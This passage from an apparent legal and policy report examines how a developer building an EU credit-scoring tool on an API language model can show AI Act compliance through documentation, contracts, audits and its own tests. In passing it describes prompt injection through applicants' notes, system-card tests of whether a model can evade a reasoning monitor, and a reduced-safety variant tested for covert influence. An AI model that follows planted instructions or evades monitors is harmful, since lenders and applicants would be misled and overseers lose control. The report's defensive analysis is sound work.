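| Updates and patches | In part: the versions covered and the document's date, but no list of changes | Often, through weekly checks |

A provider could therefore complete every field on the Form marked for downstream developers without reporting any test results. This follows from the law, since Annex XII doesn't require them either.

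Schnurr proposes the list for discussion, so the developer can't cite it as a legal requirement. He accepts that the developer can in principle measure the finished system's performance, but argues that information from the supplier can reveal causes and vulnerabilities that those tests would miss. He thinks suppliers should at least provide whatever the developer needs for compliance and cannot reasonably obtain itself. By that standard, the developer should first ask about triggers, test methods and vulnerabilities.

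Suppliers have some good reasons to be cautious, because attackers could exploit a list of weaknesses and competitors could use detailed performance data. Schnurr suggests publishing general information, sharing more sensitive results privately with each customer, and giving the most sensitive material to an authority or a trusted third party. Private sharing depends mostly on the contract, which the next section covers.

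### Robustness in system cards

System cards contain many of the test results that the Form lacks, but they often use "robustness" in a narrower sense than Article 15 does. The robustness chapter in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September 2026, covers jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. OpenAI calls the model "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

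On the reading of Article 15 described earlier, these results concern cybersecurity. They don't show whether a typing error or a reordered file changes a loan decision. Resistance to jailbreaks may not help much against dishonest applicants either, because an applicant wants the model to output "approve", which no safety filter would flag as harmful.

Prompt injection tests are more relevant to the credit tool. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports two results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5. No attack succeeded in 129 tests of the model working in a web browser. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on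 every prompt injection test in the card.

This is decent evidence that Opus 5.5 resists hidden instructions, but the rates don't carry over to the credit tool, because the tests weren't a random sample of future attacks. Resistance to hidden instructions also doesn't protect against false statements. An applicant could have the same effect as a hidden instruction by writing in the notes that "the bank has confirmed that my defaults were its own error".

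Results also depend on how people access the model. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on its own website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API without one. The credit tool uses the API with the developer's own instruction, so neither result applies to it exactly. Anthropic also ran its tests of Opus 5.5 as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production.

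The Opus 5.5 card's summary describes performance on a group of tests, including "bias and integrity", as broadly comparable to Opus 5's. A developer can't use that comparison to predict the credit tool's approval rates for two groups of applicants.

### Explanations, outside evaluations and corrections

The closest thing to a test of faithfulness in the GPT-6 Astra card is a chapter of more than 25 pages on monitorability, which is how well someone reading the model's reasoning can detect misbehaviour. It includes tests of whether the model can control its written reasoning or evade a monitor. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor through its reasoning. The developer therefore has reason to be cautious about the reasons in the final answer, which are all that an applicant receives, but can't get an error rate for them from this chapter.

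The Opus 5.5 card also includes an outside evaluation by METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced models. METR had API access for ten business days and studied whether the model would greatly accelerate AI research at Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR states that the summary does not assess whether the model has particular alignment properties. A developer who wrote "independently evaluated" in the credit tool's file on this basis would mislead the bank, because the evaluation had nothing to do with credit.

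System cards also change after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 listed several corrections two days after its release. Some figures had been labelled "Mythos" instead of "Fable", and one benchmark result had given the wrong reasoning effort. Anthropic also updated the description of a safeguard to say that it can pass requests to an Opus model, so a developer reading that entry would learn that a different model might answer some requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a change log too. Developers can check both companies' cards for changes and should keep a dated copy of each version they rely on.

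### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), the most recent edition, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use and effects. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six with some help from an AI agent. Two people independently scored each indicator for each company and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised scores by an average of about ten points.

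The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Signatories of the Code scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies.

Some of the detailed findings are more useful to the developer than the totals. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that six companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, scored no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Downstream developers are now entitled to some of this information under the Form. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlaps with its test questions. A model trained on the questions may do well on the test without being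 good at the task. Tests that use the bank's own loan files are less likely to have this problem, because the files are private.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the decline probably overstates how much disclosure fell. The researchers replaced 55 of the indicators and made several others stricter, and fewer companies submitted reports. The scores are also for models that are now old, including Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3.

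The Index measures disclosure, not quality, so IBM's score of 95 is not evidence that its model would make consistent loan decisions. Besides the total score, a developer choosing a supplier should check the indicators for version policy, change logs and compression, because these affect how long the developer's own test results remain valid.

### Turning a document into evidence

The developer can use a statement in a system card as evidence about the credit tool once they have derived a prediction from it and checked that prediction. The table gives three examples.

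| Statement | Prediction for the credit tool | Check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 resists prompt injection at least about as well as Opus 5 | An instruction in the notes rarely turns "decline" into "approve" | Add known attacks to files that the tool declines | New attacks, and lies that contain no instruction |
| Its performance on bias tests is broadly comparable to Opus 5's | Changing a name alters decisions no more often than repeating the run does | Run both versions of each file several times | Groups that the developer didn't test |
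| The Form gives a maximum input length | A serious default on the last page of a long file still counts | Move the same default from the first page to the last | Other layouts and kinds of document |

These predictions go beyond the model provider's claims. If one fails, the provider's statement may still be true, but the developer will know not to rely on it for loan files.

If the provider has published its questions and prompts, the developer should first try to reproduce the provider's result. Suppose a model card reports a score of 87% on a test of financial reasoning, and the developer runs 200 of the questions, chosen at random. If the figure holds for the service the developer is buying, the developer's score should fall between about 82% and 92% in 19 out of 20 attempts. A score of 76% would be evidence that the settings, the filters or the model differ from those the provider tested.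 At the earlier estimate of $0.08 per call, this check costs $16. Wan and colleagues found that companies frequently publish too little detail for outsiders to repeat their evaluations, so the check often won't be possible.

Reproducing the provider's result confirms its number, but the developer still needs to test the model on loan files. If the provider reports that its model reads figures from documents with 99% accuracy, a developer that checks one figure in each of 300 files should expect about three errors. It could reject the claim if it finds eight or more, since there would be only about a 1% chance of that if the claim were true.

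Finding fewer than eight errors doesn't prove the claim. The test would detect the problem only about a quarter of the time if the true error rate were 2%, and about nine times in ten if it were 4%. The developer should choose the number of files based on the error rate that would matter to the bank.

The developer should also record what it could not check. A useful entry might read: "We found no published result for consistency between identical runs of this version. We asked the provider on 3 March and had no reply by 17 March. We measured consistency on 300 of our own files." Such entries show which risks only the developer has tested and which nobody has tested. How much weight they carry in a compliance file is a legal question for a later section. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a project that compares what AI companies disclose about their models, may help the developer notice gaps.

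### How far to rely on the provider's tests

The best reason to rely on documentation is that model providers can run tests no customer can. They can read a model's original reasoning, switch off safeguards and test the model before its release. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic tested a variant with reduced safety training to see how well it could run a covert influence campaign. A small software company couldn't do this work, and it would be wasteful for every customer to try.

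System cards also contain results that are unfavorable to the company. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models it evaluated as agents, and OpenAI's admission about Astra's reasoning is another example. These disclosures make it less likely that the cards are simply marketing. They don't rule out selective reporting, because the company decides which tests to run and which to publish, and a reader can't tell how many it left out.

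The bigger problem for the credit tool is that nobody at the model provider has the job of making sure the model works for this bank. Even complete and honest cards would not solve this, because companies write them mainly to assess whether a model is safe enough to release to everyone. Much of the space goes to biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A model could pass all the tests for these risks and still change 5% of loan decisions when the documents arrive in a different order.

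It therefore makes sense for the developer to use the provider's results for properties that only the provider can test, and as a guide to where problems are likely. The accuracy figures the developer declares to the bank, and any flip rates, should come from its own tests on loan files.

### Complaints to the AI Office

If the provider withholds documentation that the Act requires, the developer can complain. Article 89(2) gives this right to downstream providers, here the software company that built the credit tool, but not to a bank that only uses it. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) offers a form for complaints about suspected breaches of Articles 53 to 55. The Commission has been enforcing these rules since 2 August 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

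Under Article 89 of the EU AI Act, a complaint must identify a point of contact at the model provider, describe the facts, name the provisions concerned and explain why the developer believes the provider broke them. The Commission also asks complainants to explain why they count as downstream providers. It encourages supporting documents, so the developer should request information in writing and keep the replies. The developer can't complain anonymously, but the Commission promises to treat complaints confidentially.

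A developer would have the strongest complaint if the provider refused to supply something listed in Annex XII. A complaint about missing robustness results would be harder to win, because the developer would have to show that it needed them to understand the model or to comply with the Act. The Code is voluntary, so missing its 14-day deadline is probably not an infringement in itself, but it could support a complaint under Article 53.

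Even a justified complaint may not help in time. The Commission's page gives no deadline for a decision, and the developer may need an answer before the bank can start using the tool. The developer may also hesitate to accuse a company whose model its product depends on.

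## Contractual rights to information, access and audit

The credit tool's developer needs a contract if it wants test results, warning of changes, an outside inspection of the service or anything else beyond the documentation that EU law requires the model provider to supply. Article 25 of the AI Act requires a contract but leaves most of its contents to the parties.

### The written agreement

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system, here the downstream developer, and any third party that supplies part of that system to specify in writing "the necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance" for the developer to comply fully with the Act. The current text, published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk as *Article 25*, includes the amendments of July 2026 and now expressly covers suppliers of AI models. Schnurr had already read the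 older word "components" as including models, so the amendment mainly stops model suppliers from refusing to sign on the ground that the article doesn't cover them.

The paragraph requires the supplier to provide what is "necessary", judged by the generally acknowledged state of the art, but doesn't specify how much information or access that is. A model provider could argue that its standard documentation is enough, while the developer could argue that it also needs the provider's results on reordered documents. Technical standards might settle such disputes, but most of those for high-risk systems were still under development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

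Companies that release tools under a free and open-source licence don't have to sign an agreement, but this exemption excludes general-purpose AI models. The maker of an open-weight model such as Qwen therefore still seems to have to sign one with the developer. In practice, a developer who downloads the weights may find nobody willing to negotiate an agreement, but will also need much less help.

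Trade secrets limit what a supplier must disclose. Article 25(5) protects them only in relation to paragraphs 2 and 3, which is odd because paragraph 4 covers most suppliers. Recital 88, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, fills the gap by stating that suppliers should not have to compromise their intellectual property or trade secrets. A supplier could almost certainly refuse to share the model's weights on this ground, but probably not the dates of filter changes.

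The Act allows but does not require the AI Office to publish voluntary model terms for these contracts. In December 2025, the Commission promised guidelines for 2026 on responsibilities along the value chain (MLex, *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says*, 2025). It was still preparing them in May 2026. Neither the guidelines nor the model terms seem to have appeared by early December 2026, so the developer has to draft its own clauses.

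### Which paragraph covers a model API

Article 25(2) is much more specific. Where it applies, the original provider must supply:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

This is close to what the credit tool's developer would like from its model provider. But the paragraph covers the company that first sold an AI system that someone else then made high-risk, or substantially modified when it was already high-risk. A model is not an AI system until further components, such as a user interface, are added, as the AI Act Service Desk explains in its answers to common questions, quoting Recital 97.

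| Situation | Provider of the high-risk system | Who owes help | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer builds the credit tool on a model API | The developer | The model provider, the host, or both | 4 |
| The bank uses a general chatbot to assess loan files | Probably the bank | The chatbot's provider, unless it ruled out high-risk use | 2 |
| The bank substantially modifies the credit tool | The bank | The developer | 2 |

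Paragraph 4 fits a bare model API better, and the July amendment strengthens that reading by naming models there. One could argue that a modern API is already a system, because the provider adds filters and hidden instructions and an API is a kind of interface. Even then, the developer has built a new product with its own instruction and name, rather than changed the purpose of somebody else's finished product.

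In the last row, the bank becomes the provider if it rewrites the lending instruction so heavily that the change counts as a substantial modification. The developer must then give the bank documentation, information about failure modes and access for testing, some of which only the model provider can supply.

Paragraph 2 does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to become a high-risk one. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a line in the terms of service is not enough to exclude a use if the seller's examples or marketing promote it. The draft also treats a system as high-risk from the start if the seller presents it as suitable for nearly everything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses.

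That gives chatbot companies a strong reason to exclude credit scoring clearly and everywhere. Doing so keeps them from becoming providers of a high-risk system and from having to help a bank that ignores the exclusion. However, the draft is not binding and deals with classification, so a court might read "clearly specified" in Article 25 somewhat differently.

### A narrow reading of the duty

Schnurr wrote his paper on Article 25 for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members are regulators and companies. He compares two ways for the developer to get information. The developer could make a separate agreement with every supplier, including those further up the chain, or deal only with its direct suppliers, who would collect what they need from their own suppliers.

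Schnurr concedes that the wording of paragraph 4 favours separate agreements. But he prefers the chain, because a developer can't sign a contract with a company that it can't identify or that doesn't know about the product. If the credit tool's developer buys its model through a cloud host, the host would owe the duty and have to get the answers from the model provider. He acknowledges that paragraph 4 barely addresses that second step, which depends on the contract between the host and the model provider.

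On his reading, a supplier has duties only if it has a direct contract with the developer "concerning that system". A model provider whose standard online terms don't mention a credit tool could claim that its contract concerns text generation in general. The developer can prevent this by naming the product and its purpose in the agreement.

Schnurr would also let suppliers exclude high-risk uses in their terms, although this would not protect a supplier that knew of and accepted such a use. Once paragraph 4 applies to a supplier, the parties can't waive the duty but can decide how to carry it out.

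A supplier would have to answer a request only if the developer tied it to a particular obligation under the Act and showed that it needed the information. The more an input affects the system's risks, the more the developer could ask about it. This favours the credit tool's developer, because the model makes the recommendation. The supplier of a currency converter, for example, would have far less to explain.

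Schnurr suggests using a trusted third party. The parties can arrange by contract for it to examine secret material and report only its conclusion. Sending the material to a regulator instead would need further guidance, because paragraph 4 frames the duty as owed to the developer.

The paper received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, but states that they bear no responsibility for its contents. Microsoft sells access to other companies' models and builds its own products on them, so it would benefit from a narrow duty, although it might also want information from its suppliers.

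### The case for wider duties

The best argument against Schnurr's reading is the text of Article 25. Paragraph 2 has an exception for providers who ruled out high-risk use. Lawmakers didn't add one to paragraph 4 when they revised both paragraphs in 2026, after the question of exclusions had come up. Paragraph 4 also doesn't require an existing contract between the supplier and the developer, and it reads more naturally as an instruction to make one.

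The developer may also struggle to get information if only the cloud host has a duty to provide it, because the host may know little about the model's training or failures. The host can ask the model provider, but may not get an answer if their contract doesn't entitle it to one.

Schnurr acknowledges that unequal power and information may prevent the parties from resolving everything by agreement. A small software company that accepts a global supplier's standard terms is an example of unequal power. Schnurr also writes that voluntary cooperation may break down after a serious incident, when it matters most. He therefore wants regulators to consider mechanisms beyond contracts.

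His practical objection still holds for some suppliers. If the credit tool used an agent that searched the web, it would be absurd to expect its developer to sign an agreement with every website. Suppliers might also withdraw from medicine or lending if they faced open-ended requests. But neither problem is very serious for a foundation model, because the developer knows who made it and the model provider chose to sell it through the host. The wider reading therefore seems better for the model provider, even if applying it to every supplier would be unworkable.

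Until a court or the Commission settles the point, a developer buying access through a host should ask for promises from both the host and the model provider. A short letter in which the model provider agrees to answer questions about one named product could be enough.

### What standard terms offer

Most API customers accept the supplier's standard terms, which are in writing and so could in principle serve as the agreement, but their notice clauses are poorly suited to a regulated product. In a 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI reserved the right to update its services periodically and promised to notify the customer if an update "materially reduces" their functionality. OpenAI (2025) issued a later version, effective from 1 January 2026, so a developer should check the current wording before relying on this clause.

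A contract that requires notice only when functionality is reduced can leave the developer unaware of important changes. Suppose an update makes the model better at arithmetic but also changes 5% of the decisions made by a developer's credit tool. OpenAI could reasonably say that functionality had improved. The developer needs notice of changes that can alter outputs, whether or not anyone considers them improvements.

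Anthropic emails customers when it updates its commercial terms, usage policy or data processing addendum. That promise is useful, but it covers only those documents, and Anthropic could add a new safety filter without changing any of them. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* also state that neither party gets any rights to the other's intellectual property beyond those the terms expressly grant, so a developer would struggle to argue that paying for the API gives it an implied right to the weights.

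Some terms may restrict testing. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause in Anthropic's terms that forbids customers from reverse engineering or duplicating the services. Sending 300 loan files twice is clearly ordinary use. It is less clear whether a customer may try to extract hidden instructions, or train a small model to imitate the tool so that somebody can inspect the imitation. The developer should get written permission for such tests, since it could lose access to the model if it breaches the terms.

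Usage policies can also prohibit a developer's product. At the end of 2025, the policies of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all allowed AI to assist with credit decisions, but on conditions. OpenAI prohibited automating high-stakes decisions about credit without human review. Google required human supervision for automated decisions in finance that could seriously harm someone's rights. Anthropic required a qualified professional to review output in areas such as finance before it reached consumers.

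A credit tool that sent refusals straight to applicants would probably have breached at least the first two conditions. But those conditions limit how a model may be used for credit; they don't exclude that use. If a policy explains how customers may use a model for credit, its author can hardly claim later that it never expected them to do so. That helps the developer even on Schnurr's narrow reading.

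Data protection law probably already gives the developer one audit right, meaning a contractual right to inspect a supplier or have a third party do it. If a company processes personal data on another's behalf, Article 28 of the GDPR requires their contract to allow audits, including inspections. The same obligations must pass down to subcontractors. In the usual arrangement, the bank decides how to use applicants' data, the developer processes it for the bank, and the model provider processes it for the developer. The audit right covers how the model provider handles the data, but not whether its model treats applicants consistently.

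### Stronger rights in banking and public procurement

Banks have much stronger rights under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied to financial firms since January 2025. Under Article 30, all their contracts for digital services must describe the service, provide for help with incidents, oblige the supplier to cooperate with supervisors, and include termination rights.

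If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the bank, an auditor it appoints and the supervisor unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. It must require the supplier to report developments that could materially affect the service, and to keep providing the service during a transition period if the bank leaves. The bank assesses whether the credit tool supports such a function, which it probably does if it handles most of the bank's loan applications.

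These duties fall first on the developer, as the bank's direct supplier. Supplementary rules from 2025 extend the audit rights to the subcontractors that matter most to a critical service, which could include the model provider and the hosting provider. The bank may insist on a right to inspect the model provider, which the developer can't grant unless it has that right itself.

The developer should raise this with the bank before choosing a model. A large bank may get terms from a model provider that a small software company can't. Cloud hosts have long sold to banks, so they may be more willing to sign DORA clauses. But the developer has to check whether those clauses cover other companies' models or only the host's own services.

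A model provider could not host a separate inspection team from every customer. DORA lets the parties agree on other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect other customers' rights, and its supplementary rules allow pooled audits, in which several financial firms inspect a supplier together. The firms share the cost, and the supplier has to prepare only once. But a pooled audit tends to cover what the participants have in common, such as security. For the credit tool, it would be more useful if each bank could also submit its own test files.

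Public buyers can use the European Commission's *Model Clauses for High-Risk AI* (2025) as a template, attaching them as a schedule to the main contract. According to Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*, the clauses are not binding, and a separate version covers AI that is not high-risk. The Commission says the clauses do not reflect its official position.

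Some contract clauses are designed for a public body buying an AI system from a supplier. A private bank could borrow from them for its contract with the developer. They need more adaptation for the developer's contract with the model provider, which holds most of the missing information.

Sanchez-Graells argues in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the clauses act as a "conveyor belt", carrying the AI Act's shortcomings into public contracts, and that using them does not in itself ensure trustworthy AI. The same point applies to the credit tool. Its contract should set a limit on the flip rate, with a sample size and a date, instead of repeating that the system must be "appropriately" robust.

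### What an auditor sees

Suppliers often answer audit requests with certificates. Anthropic, for example, offers customers reports such as SOC 2 Type II, in which an independent accountant examines whether a company's controls, mainly for security, worked over a period of months. The accountant might check who can reach the servers, who approves software changes, and how staff respond to incidents.

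The accountant's report is evidence on matters the developer can't test. If nobody can replace a model without a second person's approval, an accidental change is less likely. But the accountant may never send the model a prompt, so even an excellent report is no evidence that the credit tool's decisions are consistent.

Even for changes to the model, an audit's value depends on how the auditor samples. If the auditor picks 25 changes at random from the model provider's log and finds that all were properly approved, then at 95% confidence, at most about 11% of the logged changes lacked proper approval. The result doesn't rule out unlogged changes, which worry the developer most.

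To find changes missing from the log, the auditor has to start from the running service. On dates the model provider can't predict, the auditor could record a hash of the weights, filters and hidden instructions in use, then look for the matching entry in the log. Occasional checks would still miss short faults. With 12 random dates a year, the chance of catching a particular two-day fault is only about 6%. A record of the exact configuration behind every request would be much better, and the auditor could check its accuracy.

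An auditor who can run the model can answer more of the developer's questions. The auditor could rerun past credit decisions to confirm which model made them, test how often those decisions change on the retained version when the documents are in different positions, and read the original reasoning in disputed cases. The developer wouldn't need to see any of the secrets involved. This arrangement would put Schnurr's trusted third party into practice, and it would cover much of what the developer can't check through black-box access.

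The bank's right to choose the tests matters as much as its right to enter the model provider's premises. If the provider selects the auditor, the questions and the cases, the bank may get accurate results but learn little from them about how the model handles its own applicants.

### Clauses for the credit tool

The table sets out what the developer should ask for. The time limits are suggestions, since Article 25 has none.

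| Clause | Substance | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Named use | The contract describes the credit tool, and the model provider accepts this use | Prevents a later claim that the contract doesn't concern a high-risk system |
| Changes | 30 days' notice of any change that can alter outputs, including to weights, filters, hidden instructions, compression or routing; notice within 24 hours of an urgent security fix | Gives time to repeat the robustness tests |
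| Old versions | The tested version stays available for 90 days after its replacement, and the model provider keeps a copy for disputes | Allows comparisons and reruns |
| Testing | Permission for repeated, paired and adversarial tests through the live account, and for sharing results with the bank, auditors and authorities | Removes doubt about restrictive terms |
| Information | Known failure modes without being asked, and answers within 14 days to requests that name the legal duty concerned | Supports risk management and technical documentation |
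| Records | The exact configuration behind each request, and whether a filter or another model intervened | Supports the duty to keep logs |
| Incidents | A first answer within two days, and warning of relevant incidents at other customers | Supports investigation and reporting |
| Audit | A yearly inspection, and another after a serious incident, by an independent auditor who can run the model on cases the developer chooses | Tests what queries can't settle |
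| Chain | The host obtains the same promises from the model provider, and the bank and its supervisors can rely on them | Matches the bank's rights under DORA |
| Failure | If the supplier breaks these promises, the developer can leave without penalty and gets help during the move | Gives the promises some force |

The records clause addresses a gap in the developer's access to logs. The AI Act requires the developer to keep its system's automatic logs only if they are under its control, and Schnurr notes that API customers typically have no access to logs generated on the supplier's side. The developer could therefore comply with this duty and still be unable to find out why one applicant's file went to a different model.

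The agreement needs a separate, shorter deadline for the provider to answer questions about incidents. Suppose that for a weekend, a new filter makes the credit tool refuse nearly everyone with a foreign address. If this counts as a serious incident, the developer generally has 15 days to report it after learning of it, and must then investigate. The rules on incident reporting don't oblige the model provider to help, so the agreement under Article 25 has to. If the 14-day limit for ordinary questions applied, the provider's answer could arrive one day before the report is due.

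Schnurr distinguishes information that a supplier sends unprompted from information that a customer requests, and the contract should provide for both. The model provider should report changes and incidents unprompted, because the developer can't ask about a filter change it has never heard of. The developer should be able to ask about matters the provider has no reason to think of, such as document order.

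Few small companies will obtain every term in the table. The developer should insist first on the named use, notice of changes and permission to test. These place little burden on the model provider, which already knows when it changes the service and doesn't have to reveal how the model works. The audit clause is the hardest to obtain, and a pooled audit led by banks may be the only realistic version.

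If the model provider refuses even the clauses that are easy to grant, the developer should keep a record of the refusal and consider another supplier. It could also run an open-weight model on its own servers. Such models are some months behind the best closed ones, but the developer could inspect the weights and keep the tested version unchanged for as long as it liked. For a tool that reads loan files against a fixed set of rules, that may be a better choice than a more capable model with weak contractual rights.

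## When the evidence is enough under the law

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the developer of the credit tool carries out the conformity assessment itself (the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act), so nobody outside the company has to approve the tool before the bank starts using it. The developer therefore has to judge how much evidence is enough. A regulator may examine that evidence years later, perhaps because an applicant has complained, and the developer may not learn until then whether it judged correctly.

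### Who assesses the tool, and what goes in the file

Developers assess their own systems for nearly all the uses that Annex III of the AI Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and recruitment. The main exception is biometrics, where a notified body (an independent organisation officially authorised to assess products) must sometimes take part. Medical software goes through the assessment required by medical device law, which often involves a notified body. Under the European Union's Regulation 2026/1744, the AI Act's requirements form part of that assessment. A developer who builds a diagnostic tool on an API model will therefore often have to satisfy a notified body before selling it.

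Annex VI of the Act sets out three checks for the credit tool. The developer checks its quality management system against Article 17, examines the technical file to see whether the tool meets the requirements, and confirms that the design process and monitoring plan match the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity and registers the tool in an EU database.

Annex IV lists what the file must contain. For a tool built on someone else's model, the important items are:

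- any pre-trained systems from third parties, and how the developer used or changed them
- the measures of accuracy and robustness, why they suit the tool, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
- the changes to the tool that the developer has planned in advance
- the standards that the developer followed or, where there were none, the solutions it used instead
- the plan for monitoring the tool after its sale

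Small companies may fill in a simplified form, which the Commission still has to draw up. The amended Article 11 requires the file to "demonstrate" compliance whichever form is used, which is consistent with Cen and Alur's presumption of non-compliance. The developer must keep the file for ten years, which is probably longer than any model it describes will be on sale.

### What authorities can demand afterwards

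Because a bank uses the tool, the responsible authority will normally be the bank's supervisor. The authority can demand the technical file and the test data. It can also demand source code if it needs the code to assess compliance and has exhausted the other ways of checking. The developer can hand over its own code and its instruction to the model, but not the model's weights, which it does not have.

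If the authority can't finish an investigation because it lacks information about a general-purpose model, Article 75(3) also lets it ask the AI Office to enforce access. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. The authority could therefore end up knowing more about the model than the developer did when it signed the declaration. Under the amended Article 77, bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can also obtain the file through the authority responsible for the tool.

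If the tool falls short, the authority can order the developer to correct it or withdraw it from the market. Fines for breaching a provider's duties are capped at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for most companies and whichever is lower for small ones. A small software company with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €60,000, so losing the right to sell the tool would probably hurt it more than the fine.

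### Dates, standards and guidelines at December 2026

The high-risk requirements apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The European Union postponed them from August 2026, largely because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready.

Once the Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, according to the European Commission's request for the AI standards. So far the benefit is small. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, announced the first standard in July 2026. It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its design, testing and record-keeping. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Official Journal cited it on 14 October 2026.

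| Instrument | Position in early December 2026 | Use for the credit tool |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, on quality management | Cited in the Official Journal | Supports the company's procedures, but not the tool's robustness |
| Standards on robustness and transparency | Apparently still in development | None yet |
| Guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26 | Required, with no sign of a final version | Could explain what level of robustness is "appropriate" |
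| Guidance and template for monitoring plans | Due by 2 September 2027 | Arrives three months before the rules apply |

The robustness standard may be late too. According to Longterm Wiki, EN 18286 entered public enquiry, the stage when outsiders comment on a draft, on 30 October 2025. It was cited 349 days later. At that pace, the robustness standard would have to enter public enquiry by about 18 December 2026 to be ready when the rules begin.

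The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (November 2026) called for more openness from the organisations that write the standards. This openness matters to small developers because they have little chance of influencing a standard that may determine what their tests must show.

Standards remain voluntary, so a developer can choose its own methods and explain them in the file, and for robustness it currently has no alternative. Even a cited robustness standard would probably leave some questions open, since it would have to cover medical scanners and recruitment software as well as loans. It might well leave the developer to decide what flip rate is acceptable.

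### The argument that a model behind an API can comply

The case for compliance has three premises:

1. The Act asks for an appropriate level of robustness in the system, and doesn't require access to the inside of the model.
2. Tests of the finished system can show that it reaches this level.
3. Documents, contract terms and monitoring cover what the tests miss.

If all three hold, a developer can comply using a model that it reaches only through an API.

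The wording of the Act supports the first premise fairly well. Annex IV provides for developers using third parties' pre-trained systems, and Article 25 covers those suppliers' obligations to them. Neither provision would make much sense if only companies with access to the weights could comply.

A regulator could arguably read "appropriate" as requiring more. Article 15 also requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Suppose the model only extracted facts and ordinary code applied the bank's rules, and this design failed half as often at a similar cost. A regulator could then decide that a tool in which the model makes the whole decision is not as resilient as possible, however good its test results are.

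"As possible" can't sensibly mean "regardless of the burden", and Article 8 ties the requirements to the tool's purpose and the state of the art. But being unable to see inside the model is a poor reason for choosing a weaker design. The objection does establish that the file should explain why the developer rejected more robust alternatives, which good test scores don't explain.

The best support for the second premise is Article 9(8), which requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. The Act therefore accepts statistical evidence in principle, and a statement such as "at 95% confidence, reordering the documents changes fewer than 1% of decisions" is the right kind of claim to put in the file.

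A flip rate of 1% may still be too high. If the bank receives 20,000 applications a year, that rate means the order of the documents decides the outcome for 200 people. A flip between "approve" and "refer" may delay an applicant by a few days, while one between "approve" and "decline" may lose them the loan, so the developer should set a separate, stricter limit for flips of the second kind. It could also give each of 300 old files to two credit officers and record how often they disagree, since a tool less consistent than the people it assists would be hard to defend.

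The more serious objection to the second premise is that neither random samples nor adversarial tests can put an upper limit on the risk of manipulation. The premise is false for this risk, at least when a tool lets the model read free-text notes and approve loans on its own. The developer has to change the tool's design, for example by not giving the model the notes.

The third premise is the weakest. The documentation that EU law requires need not include robustness results, small customers may not get the contract terms they want, and monitoring detects a fault only after it has affected someone. With 20,000 applications a year, a model change that made 5% of decisions wrong would affect about 19 applicants in the week before the next check.

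Nobody, including a company that trains its own model, can remove all risk. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, and 19 wrong decisions may be acceptable if the bank can find and correct them, but would not be if they were irreversible. The bank can correct them only if it stores the files and goes back to the applicants. The premise therefore holds for a developer who has secured notice of changes, keeps good records and can undo mistakes, but not for one who has only a standard contract and a dashboard.

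On balance, the argument seems right for accidental errors on familiar kinds of file. Tests alone can't support its claims about deliberate manipulation or explanations, so for those it depends on developers limiting what the model does.

### Training data and bias tests

The argument above is only about robustness, but the file must also cover data. Article 10 sets quality criteria for the data used to develop high-risk systems, and it could be a bigger problem for an API customer than Article 15.

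The amended paragraph 1 applies to systems that use techniques involving training models with data. A language model is built with such techniques, so on one reading the developer would have to show that the foundation model's training data meets the criteria, which a developer with only API access can't do. But under paragraph 6, the criteria apply only to the testing data if a system's development doesn't use training techniques. This could cover a developer who calls an unchanged model, because that developer doesn't train anything.

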